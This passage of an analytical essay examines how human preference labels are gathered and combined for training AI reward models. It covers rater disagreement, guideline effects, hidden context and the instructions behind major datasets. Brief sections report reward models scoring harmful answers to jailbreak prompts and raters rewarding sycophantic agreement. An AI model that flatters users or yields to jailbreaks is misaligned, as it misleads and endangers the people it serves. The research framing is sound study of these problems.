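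Predicting each rater's label and then taking a majority vote matched the real majority labels slightly better than training on majority labels. It scored 59.5 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, compared with 57.3. It took less than two minutes longer to train and better predicted which posts people would disagree about. Results were mixed on labels for six emotions, partly because some raters had labelled too little for the software to learn how they label.

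Jury learning goes further and lets the developer choose whose predicted votes count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Jury Learning*, using 107,620 social media comments that five people each had rated for toxicity. It works as follows:

1. A model learns to predict how each of the 17,280 raters would score a new comment, from the text, the groups the rater belongs to and the rater's past scores.
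2. The developer describes a jury, such as six women and six men.
3. The software randomly picks twelve raters who fit, predicts their scores and averages them.
4. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and takes the median result.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as juries drawn from the dataset's own raters would have had, and they changed 14% of the classifications. If a developer gave the 20% group in the example seven of the twelve seats, a majority vote would change every "harmless" label to "harmful". Designing a jury makes the choice of jurors visible, but it leaves open who should get the seats.

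The model predicts the score each juror would give a new comment, which the jurors themselves never see. Its predictions were off by 0.62 points on average, on a scale from 0 to 4 where a score of 1 or more counts as toxic. That was much better than a standard model's 1.05 points, but still large enough to put many borderline votes on the wrong side of the threshold.

### When raters were applying a guideline

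All these methods preserve whatever the labels contain. Suppose the company tells 100 raters to prefer the answer that says more clearly when to see a doctor. Of these, 70 personally prefer the blunt headache answer, but all 100 follow the rule. The cautious answer gets 80 votes from raters who think "make an appointment" is the clearer advice, and the blunt one gets 20 from raters who think "if it gets worse or lasts another week" is clearer.

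A developer who keeps every label will record an 80 to 20 split. The split reflects a disagreement about the word "clearly", though it may look like a minority that values directness. A model of each rater would learn how that person reads the rule, and a jury would combine different readings of it. None of these methods would reveal that 70 people liked the blunt answer better.

A clearer rule makes the problem worse. If the company had told raters to choose the answer that recommends an appointment, all 100 labels would have gone to that answer and there would be no disagreement to keep. Perspectivists look for personal views in the disagreement between labels, but a well-followed guideline, like the detailed one in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, can hide those views by making the labels agree.

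The remaining disagreement is still useful because it shows the company where its rule is unclear. It may also partly reflect raters' values, since someone who dislikes a rule may read it narrowly, but the labels alone don't show how much. The Gab data have this ambiguity. The dataset's definition of hate speech includes language that attacks human dignity or supports hateful ideology, so the 18 raters may have differed in their views, in their reading of the definition, or in both.

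Perspectivists recognise the problem. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) lists misread guidelines among the causes of disagreement, and Xu and Jurgens conclude that current methods pay too little attention to how task design produces it. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues give the fullest reply in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024). They observe that many tasks mix personal judgment with rules, and that requesters often leave the limits of acceptable disagreement unstated. For example, raters may reasonably label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Fleisig and colleagues want requesters to set these limits before labelling starts, state them openly and publish them with the data.

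This is a good reply for new datasets. A company could tell raters to reject any answer that gives dangerous advice, and otherwise to choose the one they would rather receive. Disagreement among raters over two safe answers would then be much better evidence of what people like. The reply helps less with old datasets if nobody kept the instructions.

Stating the limits also doesn't remove unwritten expectations. The Venezuelan workers whose instructions said that the requester valued their opinion also read that low-quality answers would get them banned. Fleisig and colleagues suggest filtering out careless raters by checking whether each rater's answers are consistent, not whether they match other raters' answers. This would protect honest dissenters, but it would also let through someone who always guesses what the requester wants. Fleisig and colleagues also advise telling raters what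 the labels are for. Over two thirds of workers in one survey thought that knowing the purpose would help them, but it also gives raters more clues about which answers the requester hopes for.

Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) come closest to raising this worry in *The Consensus Trap*, a review of 346 papers. They write that insecure workers "prioritize requester compliance over honest subjectivity" to avoid losing money. They also call disagreement a "high-fidelity signal", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim. If raters hide unpopular views to protect their income, the disagreement in the data understates how much people differ. Changing the software that combines labels won't fix this unless requesters also stop penalising honest dissent.

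### When there has to be one label

A platform must either leave a post up or take it down, however many opinions its dataset preserves. Gordon and colleagues accept that no classifier can satisfy everyone when people disagree this much. If the platform has a written policy, users can also reasonably expect similar posts to get the same treatment.

Majority vote works well when raters are applying a clear policy, because there is something close to a right answer and the main risk is that raters make mistakes. If each rater applies the policy correctly 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five will be right about 99% of the time. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) warns that modelling every perspective on a factual task adds needless complexity. A reading of the policy that only a few raters share may still deserve attention, but whoever wrote the policy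 can settle the question by rewriting the unclear wording.

This defence doesn't extend to letting five randomly chosen people vote on what the policy should be. The result would depend on which people were chosen, and nobody could look up the rule or challenge it. Fleisig and colleagues make a similar complaint about norms that exist only as an average of labels.

A single decision also doesn't have to follow the majority. Zhang and colleagues mention developers who want a model to refuse a request if any user thinks it should. With five raters per post, that rule would flag 67% of the posts that 20% of raters find harmful, compared with 5.8% under majority vote. But it would also let one careless rater get a harmless post flagged. If raters wrongly flag a harmless post 5% of the time, the rule would flag about 23% of harmless posts.

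With chatbots, developers may be able to avoid some of these choices by writing a better answer. Fleisig and colleagues give the example of two raters, one who wants a concise response and one who wants a response free of discrimination, and note that a third response could be both. A headache answer could be as short as the blunt one and still name the symptoms that need urgent care. Raters on both sides of the original vote might all prefer it.

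## Telling a rater's own view from a followed norm

Keeping every rater's label preserves the disagreement between raters, but it doesn't show whether each rater was reporting a value or applying a norm. Ordinary preference labels can't settle this, however many a company collects. Experiments could settle part of it by changing one influence on raters at a time or asking them more than one question.

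### A score made of several influences

Suppose the gap between two answers' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula is a weighted sum of three influences on the rater:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(w_V V + w_G G + w_M M\big)$$

Here $V$ is how much better the rater personally thinks answer A is than answer B, $G$ is how strongly the guidelines favour A, and $M$ is the majority answer the rater expects (1 for A, −1 for B). Each weight $w$ is how much that influence matters to the rater. The formula only illustrates the problem. Real raters may not add up their reasons this way, and some may treat a guideline as decisive.

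In the headache example, let A be the cautious answer and B the blunt one. The guidelines favour caution by two points, and two raters both expect most of their colleagues to choose it:

| | Own value | Guidelines | Expected majority | Total | Chance of choosing the cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater who prefers the cautious answer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 | 88% |
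| Rater who prefers the blunt answer | 1 × (−1) = −1 | 1 × 2 = 2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 2 | 88% |

The two raters' labels look the same, although the raters disagree about which answer is better. If the company dropped the guideline, the rater who prefers caution would choose the cautious answer 73% of the time, and the other rater would choose it 50% of the time.

### Unanimous labels for a norm that nobody holds

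Now suppose there is no guideline and all 100 raters prefer the blunt answer by one point. Each wrongly believes that the others prefer the cautious one, and each gives the expected majority a weight of 6. The total in favour of the cautious answer is $-1 + 6 = 5$, so each rater chooses it 99.3% of the time. All 100 labels will favour the cautious answer about half the time, even though none of the raters prefers it.

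If someone convinced these raters that their colleagues prefer the blunt answer, the total would become $-1 - 6 = -7$, and almost all the labels would switch even though no rater's values had changed.

The example requires raters to care much more about agreeing with each other than about which answer is better. That might be realistic if they could lose their jobs over low agreement, but it seems unlikely for people on flat pay who never learn how others answered.

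### Why more labels don't help

If 88 of 100 labels are cautious, a company can estimate the total at 2 points, give or take about 0.6. With 8,800 of 10,000, the margin shrinks to about 0.06. But the extra labels don't show how much of the total comes from values, guidelines or expectations, because countless combinations of the three add up to 2.

Labels on other subjects help identify a rater's own view only if the company makes further assumptions. If the guidelines don't mention recipes, labels on recipes can't reflect a rule about them. But a rater who likes blunt recipes may still want cautious medical advice, so the company can't infer the rater's view on medical advice from the recipe labels alone.

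A reward model trained on the headache labels receives only the text as input, so it treats whatever led raters to their choices as a quality of the answer. Even if raters chose caution only because they expected their colleagues to, the model may score any answer higher for recommending an appointment.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects labels but isn't available to the reward model, including who the rater is and which objective the rater had in mind. They point out that raters who interpret the same instructions differently may pursue different objectives without anyone recording the difference.

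Standard preference learning provably combines hidden contexts according to the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to another option, averaged over all the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

Suppose raters also rank a third headache answer, which refuses to discuss medical questions. Of these raters, 60% go by their own values and rank the blunt answer first, the cautious one second and the refusal last. The other 40% follow a guideline that ranks the cautious answer first, the refusal second and the blunt answer last.

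| Answer | Preferred to blunt | Preferred to cautious | Preferred to refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Cautious | 40% | | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | | 20% |

The blunt answer beats each of the others, but the cautious answer has the highest average because everyone prefers it to the refusal. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these figures scores the cautious answer 0.3 points above the blunt one. It therefore predicts that 58% of raters will choose the cautious answer when comparing the two, but only 40% do. Without the refusal in the data, the model would have ranked the blunt answer first.

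The Borda count also takes little account of how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students. If reading about the grant lowers satisfaction by one unit for each of the 80% who don't need it and raises it by twenty units for each of the other 20%, the average student gains 3.2 units. But 80% of comparisons favor leaving the grant out, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

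When hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, preference learning still puts the answers in order of their average value. A guideline instead pushes raters consistently towards cautious answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Recovering that order still wouldn't be enough to learn what raters value, because the averages would include scores from raters who were applying the guideline.

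Their experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which raters judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each set of judgments and a third on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

| Training labels | Scored the harmful answer above the safe one | Accuracy in predicting helpfulness labels |
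|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Changing the question given to raters can apparently produce very different reward models. However, the two halves of the dataset also contain different kinds of conversations, which may explain part of the difference.

The researchers also trained models that predict a range of scores for each answer, and calculated how much of the variation in scores the text explained. In one version, the text explained 89% for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. This method can therefore show that something hidden is affecting the labels, but not what it is. It would not detect anything unusual if every rater followed the same guideline.

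### Giving raters different instructions at random

Researchers have asked people to repeat comparisons of AI responses, and companies collect choices from ordinary users. But no published study appears to have separated raters' own values from the norms they follow in these comparisons by randomising instructions, asking raters to predict others' answers or pushing them in opposite directions.

The most direct experiment would copy the one Röttger and colleagues ran with tweets. A company would give the same pairs of AI responses to two randomly chosen groups of raters, asking one group to give its own view and the other to apply the guidelines. If 27% of the own-view group and 88% of the guidelines group choose the cautious headache answer, the instructions have shifted the preference from one point in favour of the blunt answer to two points in favour of the cautious one.

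With random assignment, a difference that large has to come from the instructions. The company still has to assume that raters who were asked for their own view gave it. If those raters guessed that the company likes caution and answered accordingly, the experiment will underestimate how much the guidelines override raters' values. The experiment also measures only an average effect, so the company can't tell from the labels whether a given rater abandoned their own view or already agreed with the guidelines.

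### Asking for an answer and a prediction

Raters can also answer each comparison twice, first with the response they prefer and then with the one they think others will prefer. Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues (2024), in *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, call the second answer "vicarious annotation" and use it to break down disagreement between raters. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) applied the idea to US politics, asking people what offended them and what they thought would offend others. The Bayesian truth serum uses a similar pair of questions to calculate payments.

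The paired questions could expose a norm that few raters hold. If 90 of 100 raters say they prefer the blunt headache answer but on average predict that only 30 will, they have badly misjudged each other. The company could then look at the labels these raters gave in their ordinary work. Where a rater's own answer and prediction differ and no guideline applies, a label that matches the prediction suggests that the rater chose what they thought others preferred.

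This works only if raters answer the private question honestly and don't adjust one answer to fit the other. People also tend to assume that others share their opinions, which makes the two answers harder to tell apart. Letting raters answer anonymously would help with honesty, and asking the questions in random order would show whether one question affects the answer to the other.

An OpenAI dataset described in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to this design. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot answers to each prompt, once by their own values and again by what would be best for the world. For a question about whether people should stop eating beef, one participant's personal favourite was an answer that defended beef's place in many cultures, but the same participant ranked it last for the world.

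People can evidently tell the two questions apart, at least sometimes. But a judgment about what is best for the world is still the participant's own opinion. It doesn't show which answer they expected other people to choose or thought OpenAI wanted.

### Pushing raters both ways, or hiding the requester

Researchers could adapt the method of de Quidt and colleagues to measure how much raters' guesses about what the company wants affect their choices. They would tell one random group that the company hopes for cautious answers and another that it hopes for direct ones. If 62% of the first group and 55% of the second chose the cautious headache answer, the share among raters uninfluenced by such guesses should lie in between. The cautious answer would then have a majority whatever raters thought the company wanted. If the shares were 62% and 40%, the cautious answer might not have a majority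 without the influence of those guesses.

But a single message may not outweigh months of feedback from the same company, and some raters may deliberately go against the message. Any guidelines also still apply, so the range shows how much raters' guesses about the company matter, but not what they would choose without its rules.

Another approach is to remove the clues. An outside research group could recruit the raters, pay a flat rate and leave out the company's name, guidelines and examples. This would show what people choose without that information, provided they don't invent a purpose for the task. Orne's participants tended to look for one, and experienced raters may keep applying rules they learned on earlier jobs.

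Ordinary users have no guidelines to apply. *Users as Annotators* (2025) describes how ChatGPT occasionally shows users two responses to the same question and asks which they prefer. These users are unpaid and want a good answer, but they may click carelessly. The paper proposes a statistical model of their behaviour to filter out poor labels. A company couldn't measure the effect of its guidelines just by comparing users' choices with raters' labels, because the two groups are different people judging different prompts.

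*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* used paid participants but kept some of the advantages of asking users, because participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history. The researchers kept the judgments of 87 participants. In each comparison, one answer drew on personal information about the participant and the other didn't. Participants had just built a profile of their own memories, so they could easily have guessed that the study was about personalisation. If they assumed the researchers hoped it would work, they showed little sign of wanting to please them. When the AI had ordinary instructions about using memories, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other in 41.9%.

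### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a comparison shows whether a rater's choice is stable. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants preferred the same response in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68.0%. People who choose their favourite 80% of the time on each occasion would repeat their choice about as often, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Some of the other 24 pairs may have been ties the second time rather than reversals. Agreement was higher where participants had first called a response "much" better, so the researchers used only those pairs to train and test their model.

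The most ambitious use of such tests comes from Ghafouri and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They argue that before developers decide how to combine people's preferences, they should check that the labels contain preferences at all. They draw on decades of research on surveys. In 1964, for example, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions at different times often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues divide raters' responses into four types:

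| Type | What lies behind the response | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, but the task demands an answer | Wildly different scores for a routine exchange | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Different scores for the same content in different words | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
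| Measurement artifact | A misread response or a misunderstood scale | A high score for an obvious failure | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not fully settled | Similar scores over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

Their first test used PRISM, in which people scored chatbot responses out of 100. They found 44 cases where one person had given identical responses to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem either balanced or evasive. Four were artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words. The last case was a genuine but unsettled preference.

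The researchers chose these cases for their inconsistency, so the 57% share of non-attitudes doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM as a whole. The classification also depended on the researchers' view of whether anyone could reasonably care about the content. They report that all inconsistent scores for greetings and similar exchanges were non-attitudes, but this follows almost directly from how they defined the term.

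It is also unclear how often people in PRISM were inconsistent. The main text reports differences of at least 15 points in 19.9% of pairs of near-identical exchanges (136 of 683), but an appendix gives 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity cutoff. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

### Two wordings of the same request

The second test used a dataset in which people judged how harmful prompts were, not which AI response was better. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each score the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100 and told them to rely on their own values and judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues picked seven pairs of similar prompts. They considered the two prompts equivalent in three pairs and expected people to find one more harmful than the other in the remaining four.

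For the equivalent pairs, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one participant gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a similar request that mentioned suppressing automatic shutdown. For the other four pairs, 7.9% of the paired scores differed by more than 15 points in the unexpected direction. In a small follow-up survey with other participants, about two of 15 people changed their scores by at least 15 points when the wording changed.

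Some of these differences may be reasonable. Both prompts in one supposedly equivalent pair ask how to find weaknesses in an app, but only one adds "without exploiting them". In a pair about self-injury, the researchers treated a similar statement of good intentions as a reason to find a prompt less harmful. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the researchers acknowledge that others might disagree.

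### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues then measured how consistent each person was across all of PluriHarms. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or harm to children, and calculated

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's scores within a theme}}{\text{variance expected if the prompts were grouped at random}}$$

A value near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across randomly selected prompts. People below the median on this measure gave harm scores averaging 13.19 points higher than those of people above it. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters bias the results towards leniency when everyone is treated equally, rather than just adding noise. Demographic and psychological traits were weak predictors of inconsistency, so a company couldn't easily screen for it.

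But the measure can penalise careful judgment. Li and colleagues chose prompts that range from harmless to very harmful. A rater who scores every privacy prompt 80 looks perfectly consistent, while one who scores the mild ones 20 and the serious ones 90 looks inconsistent. The more lenient raters may have been less stable, or they may have paid more attention to differences between prompts.

One of the paper's best-known figures, a difference of more than 13 points in average ratings, is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the raters. The abstract describes it as the effect of filtering out highly inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by 6.6 points, about half as much. The abstract also reports that filtering flips the majority's harm judgment for 18.6% of prompts.

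To get the majority judgments, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters at random and used a score of 50 as the threshold for harmful. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters flipped 17 of the 150 judgments, or 11.3%, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from, but the paper doesn't show the calculation. It also doesn't report how many judgments would flip after removing half the raters at random. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that whether such filtering produces better reward models is still an open question.

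### Why a rule-follower passes

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency tests can't detect raters who steadily apply an unexpected meaning. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable answers, even if the requester meant something closer to "supportive". A rater who applies a written rule should also give stable answers, because the rule doesn't change between the first rating and the second.

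Such a rater may even do better on the test than someone who answers sincerely. Suppose the guidelines put the cautious headache answer four points ahead for a rater who follows them. This rater chooses it 98% of the time and gives the same label twice in 96% of cases. Another rater has a personal preference of one point for the blunt answer, chooses it 73% of the time, and gives the same label twice in only 61% of cases. A company that required 70% consistency would keep the rater who followed the guidelines and remove the one who reported their own values.

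Consistency tests are still useful for finding careless labels and questions on which people have no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-label job would add $250 to its $5,000 cost. To find out how raters understand the criteria, they recommend interviewing 10 to 20 of them and checking statistically whether groups interpret the same items differently. Interviews might reveal when raters followed a written rule, since raters have little reason to hide it. Interviews are less likely to reveal guesses about what the company wants, which raters may not admit or even notice making.

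A company could also check whether raters' labels fit with their other attitudes, as we would expect if the labels reflect personal values. Li and colleagues measured participants' values, moral views, empathy and backgrounds. These traits explained about 2% of the variation in harm scores, or 7% when the analysis allowed them to interact. Most of the variation came from the prompts, so labels may be only weakly connected to raters' traits even when raters are told to use their own values. A weak connection alone is poor evidence that raters were following a norm.

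The company can learn more from repeating a question if it changes the instructions in between. It could ask raters to judge the headache answers under its guidelines, then ask for their own view a month later. Raters who switch to the blunt answer were probably following the rule, while those who still choose the cautious one may value caution or may have got used to the rule. In experiments by Treiman and colleagues, people similarly kept refusing unfair offers after they had stopped training an AI. The company could check for habit by asking a random half of the raters for their own view before they see the guidelines.

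## What published preference datasets asked raters to report

Two datasets can store their labels in the same format but record different things. For *CommunityBench* (2026), which tests how well AI responses fit particular communities, three annotators compared pairs of responses. They were told to avoid personal bias and judge only by a written profile of the community. Raters for Meta's Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, received nearly the opposite instruction, under the heading "Personal Opinion Only".

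Other well-known sources of labels used different questions. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) introduced Anthropic's labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) introduced the PRISM ratings. *HelpSteer2* (2024) presents a dataset from the chipmaker Nvidia. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

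| Dataset | Year | Raters | Instruction | Quality control | Most defensible reading of a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, helpfulness | 2022 | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | Choose the more helpful and honest response | Spot checks of raters' writing | The rater's idea of helpfulness, influenced by Anthropic's advice |
| Anthropic, harmlessness | 2022 | Crowdworkers, mostly in the US | Provoke bad behaviour and choose the more harmful response | Spot checks of raters' writing | Which response the rater thought more harmful |
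| PRISM | 2024 | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Rate each response from "Terrible" to "Perfect" | Discouraged AI-written survey answers | How much the participant liked a response in their own conversation |
| HelpSteer2 | 2024 | A contractor's raters, at least three per response | Score five defined attributes from 0 to 4 | Clarified guidelines, left out the most divided items | How well the response met the guidelines, as raters understood them |
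| Chatbot Arena | From 2023 | Visitors to the site | Vote for the better of two answers | Hid model names until the vote | What one self-selected user favoured for one prompt |
| Community Alignment | 2025 | 3,603 people in five countries | Choose by personal opinion and ignore what the company might value | Attention tests, audits of written reasons | The rater's own view, if the rater followed the instruction |

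### Anthropic's advice to its raters

Anthropic mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, but it also gave them considerable guidance, which Bai and colleagues describe in their appendix. Raters could open a page of detailed instructions with examples, and the researchers wrote to regular raters every day on Slack, where the group discussed difficult cases.

Anthropic wanted raters to reward polite, honest answers and never to reward made-up facts. On important or sensitive questions, it wanted the AI to be humbler and "encourage you to seek expert advice". A rater who had read all the instructions and examples would still have had to decide between the two headache answers. The rule about expert advice seems to favour the cautious one, but the blunt one does much the same as an answer that Anthropic presented as good. That answer, about introducing a new dog to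 a cat, gives practical advice first and recommends a vet or trainer only if serious problems arise.

Raters also didn't always follow the advice. Anthropic warned them to be very suspicious of web links, because the AI often made them up, but Bai and colleagues found that raters often preferred responses with links that didn't work.

Anthropic's researchers and raters agreed about 63% of the time on about 320 comparisons. If chance agreement is 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26, not far above the 0.20 among people giving their own opinions in the hate speech experiment by Röttger and colleagues. The researchers suspected that these comparisons were unusually hard, but with agreement this low, the labels can't closely match Anthropic's own views. They also aren't a broad sample of human values, since roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data when Anthropic picked its regular raters.

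The harmlessness labels are easy to misread because raters chose the *more harmful* of two responses. They first tried to get the AI to misbehave, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery. To train a harmless model, Anthropic had to treat the other response as the better one. The labels therefore record which response raters considered more harmful, not necessarily which one they would have preferred to read. Bai and colleagues later recommended that other developers ask raters to pick the better response instead.

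### Nvidia's definition of "helpful"

Nvidia defined its terms in much more detail. For *HelpSteer* (2023), the first dataset in the series, about 200 US raters scored responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The guidelines defined each attribute and explained what each score meant. At least two people then reviewed each annotation.

HelpSteer2 used the same five attributes. Early in the project, raters' agreement on helpfulness had a weighted kappa of 0.465. This version of kappa squares the difference between two scores, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 0 and 1. The researchers then agreed with their contractor on how to handle difficult cases, such as scoring helpfulness when the user's request is unclear, and kappa rose to 0.706.

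There was no control group, so practice may explain part of that rise. But a ruling on unclear requests can change a rater's score without changing their opinion of the response. A high helpfulness score in HelpSteer2 therefore means that a response did well by a standard that Nvidia and its contractor worked out together. Someone who wants to know whether ordinary people find the response useful would have to ask them separately.

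### Ratings and votes without guidelines

PRISM deliberately did not tell participants what a good response was. They talked to AI models about subjects they chose and rated each response on a slider that didn't show them the number. Kirk and colleagues chose the slider partly because they thought it would encourage subjective ratings.

The task still influenced participants in other ways. They had to hold two conversations about their values and two about something controversial, which significantly changed what they discussed. Before the conversations, they also rated how important it was that an AI be factual, safe, creative and so on, which may have led some to look for those qualities in the responses.

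Visitors to Chatbot Arena have even less reason to please a requester, since nobody pays them or rejects their work. But some may be testing the models rather than looking for help. Someone who enters a riddle may vote for the model that solves it, even if they would rather use the other for advice.

Kirk and colleagues used the same method to rank models on the PRISM and Arena data. OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM than in the Arena data, while open models such as Zephyr-7B did significantly better. The researchers suggest that this may be because PRISM's prompts were more cultural and controversial, while the Arena's included more coding and practical tasks, and that differences in the two groups' backgrounds and incentives may also have mattered. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it shows that a ranking of models by "human preference" may not hold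 for other people doing another task.

### Whether an instruction to be personal works

Community Alignment's instructions address institutional norms more directly than those of the other datasets. Meta told raters, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." It also asked them to be honest and not to let news articles or social media trends influence them.

An instruction to give a personal opinion is itself a task norm, since a conscientious rater gives one partly because the requester asked. A rater who complies is still giving their own opinion, as is a poll respondent who is asked for theirs. However, it is difficult to find out whether raters complied.

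The attention tests and the audits of written reasons don't test whether raters followed the instruction, and there appears to be no published outside test that does. Meta removed more than 350 people who failed multiple checks, but a rater who carefully chose what Meta seemed to want and explained the choice well would have passed both kinds of check.

The audits could even discourage raters from reporting their own preferences. Raters had to explain their reasoning in detail, and it may be easier to defend an answer as balanced than to admit liking it because it was flattering. The instructions also told raters that they would "help shape the future of AI-generated content". Some may have picked what they thought a chatbot should say to everybody, like the people in experiments by Treiman and colleagues who refused unfair offers in order to teach an AI.

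Meta asked raters to choose answers that fit their "personal preferences, values, and interests", which can favor different answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* asked a narrower question, which answer participants would prefer to receive, so its labels are easier to interpret.

Meta could test the instruction by leaving out the line about the company for a random half of raters. But if the two halves chose alike, Meta would need to ask further questions to find out whether raters had ignored the line or hadn't been thinking about the company in the first place.

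There is some indirect evidence in the labels. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), a study of sycophancy, examined whether Community Alignment's US raters favoured responses that agreed more with the user:

| What the user's message contained | Chosen response agreed more | Equal | Chosen response agreed less |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invalid factual claim | 29.3% | 51.5% | 19.2% |
| A contested factual claim | 20.6% | 54.4% | 25.0% |
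| A contested moral or interpersonal claim | 27.2% | 50.6% | 22.2% |
| A contested view of themselves | 20.2% | 45.3% | 34.5% |

Raters leaned towards agreement with false claims, which they should have marked down most of all if they had all been applying a rule against flattery. This fits people giving their own reactions better than people enforcing a policy, although the responses that agreed more may also have been better in other ways. The sample is also small. Each choice among four responses seems to count as three comparisons, so the 375 comparisons in the first row would come from about 125 choices.

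### Answers that raters never see

Even an honest rater can only choose from the responses provided. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious rater may want a reply that draws on faith, but if all four responses are secular, the label can't record that preference.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* found that AI models' responses to everyday prompts rarely varied much in the values they expressed. When a model wrote four responses independently, at least one leaned towards traditional values only 15% of the time, on average. When the researchers asked for four responses representing diverse values, this rose to 60%. They used the second method for the Community Alignment dataset.

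A dataset built the ordinary way may therefore make raters look more alike than they are, whatever instructions they were given. But under the new method, a rater who sees four responses with plainly different outlooks could guess that the study is about values, and may then choose more ideologically than they would in an ordinary chat.

### Stated priorities and actual ratings

Because PRISM participants rated the importance of various qualities before they rated any responses, researchers can compare the two. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this for 1,396 participants and 29,347 responses. They compared only responses to the same prompt, so a generous rater or an easy question couldn't distort the results. In simplified form, they modelled a rating as

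$$s = \alpha + \sum_k (\beta_k + \gamma_k S_k)\, x_k$$

Here $\alpha$ is a baseline for the conversation, and $x_k$ is how much of feature $k$ a response has relative to the competing responses. The weight $\beta_k$ is how many points people typically give for that feature. $S_k$ is the priority the participant gave the matching quality in the survey, and $\gamma_k$ is how much those points increase with that priority. If stated priorities guide ratings, $\gamma_k$ should be above zero.

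The typical rewards, in points on a scale from 1 to 100, were as follows:

| Feature | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases expressing caution | +0.05 |
| Refusals and AI disclaimers | −2.14 |

The survey asked about safety but not about length, formatting or refusals. Participants rated safety at 80.5 out of 100 on average, but phrases expressing caution barely raised the ratings they gave to responses. A developer who trained a model on those response ratings would have little reason to expect it to prefer the cautious headache answer. However, counting such phrases doesn't show whether caution was appropriate, and most of the conversations weren't about medicine.

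PRISM's participants may have rewarded longer responses for more than surface style. PRISM instructed its models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, and at that length an extra sentence may add something useful. Participants also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative. The ratings are consistent with participants liking length itself, wanting the extra information, or sharing a belief that a thorough answer is a good one.

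Whether stated priorities mattered depended on how the researchers measured the qualities. When they used features of the text, such as the number of figures and names for factuality, the average $\gamma_k$ was 0.09 points, indistinguishable from zero. When they used other participants' opinions of the model that had written the response, it rose to 0.93. For example, people who prioritised creativity tended to favour models that others found creative. The average fell to −0.06 when the researchers deliberately mismatched priorities and qualities, so the result doesn't just reflect a general preference for good models.

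This is fairly good evidence that participants' own values affected the labels, although the effect is small compared with the effect of length. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations also gave less credit for length in later ones. PRISM had no guideline on length, so this looks like personal taste.

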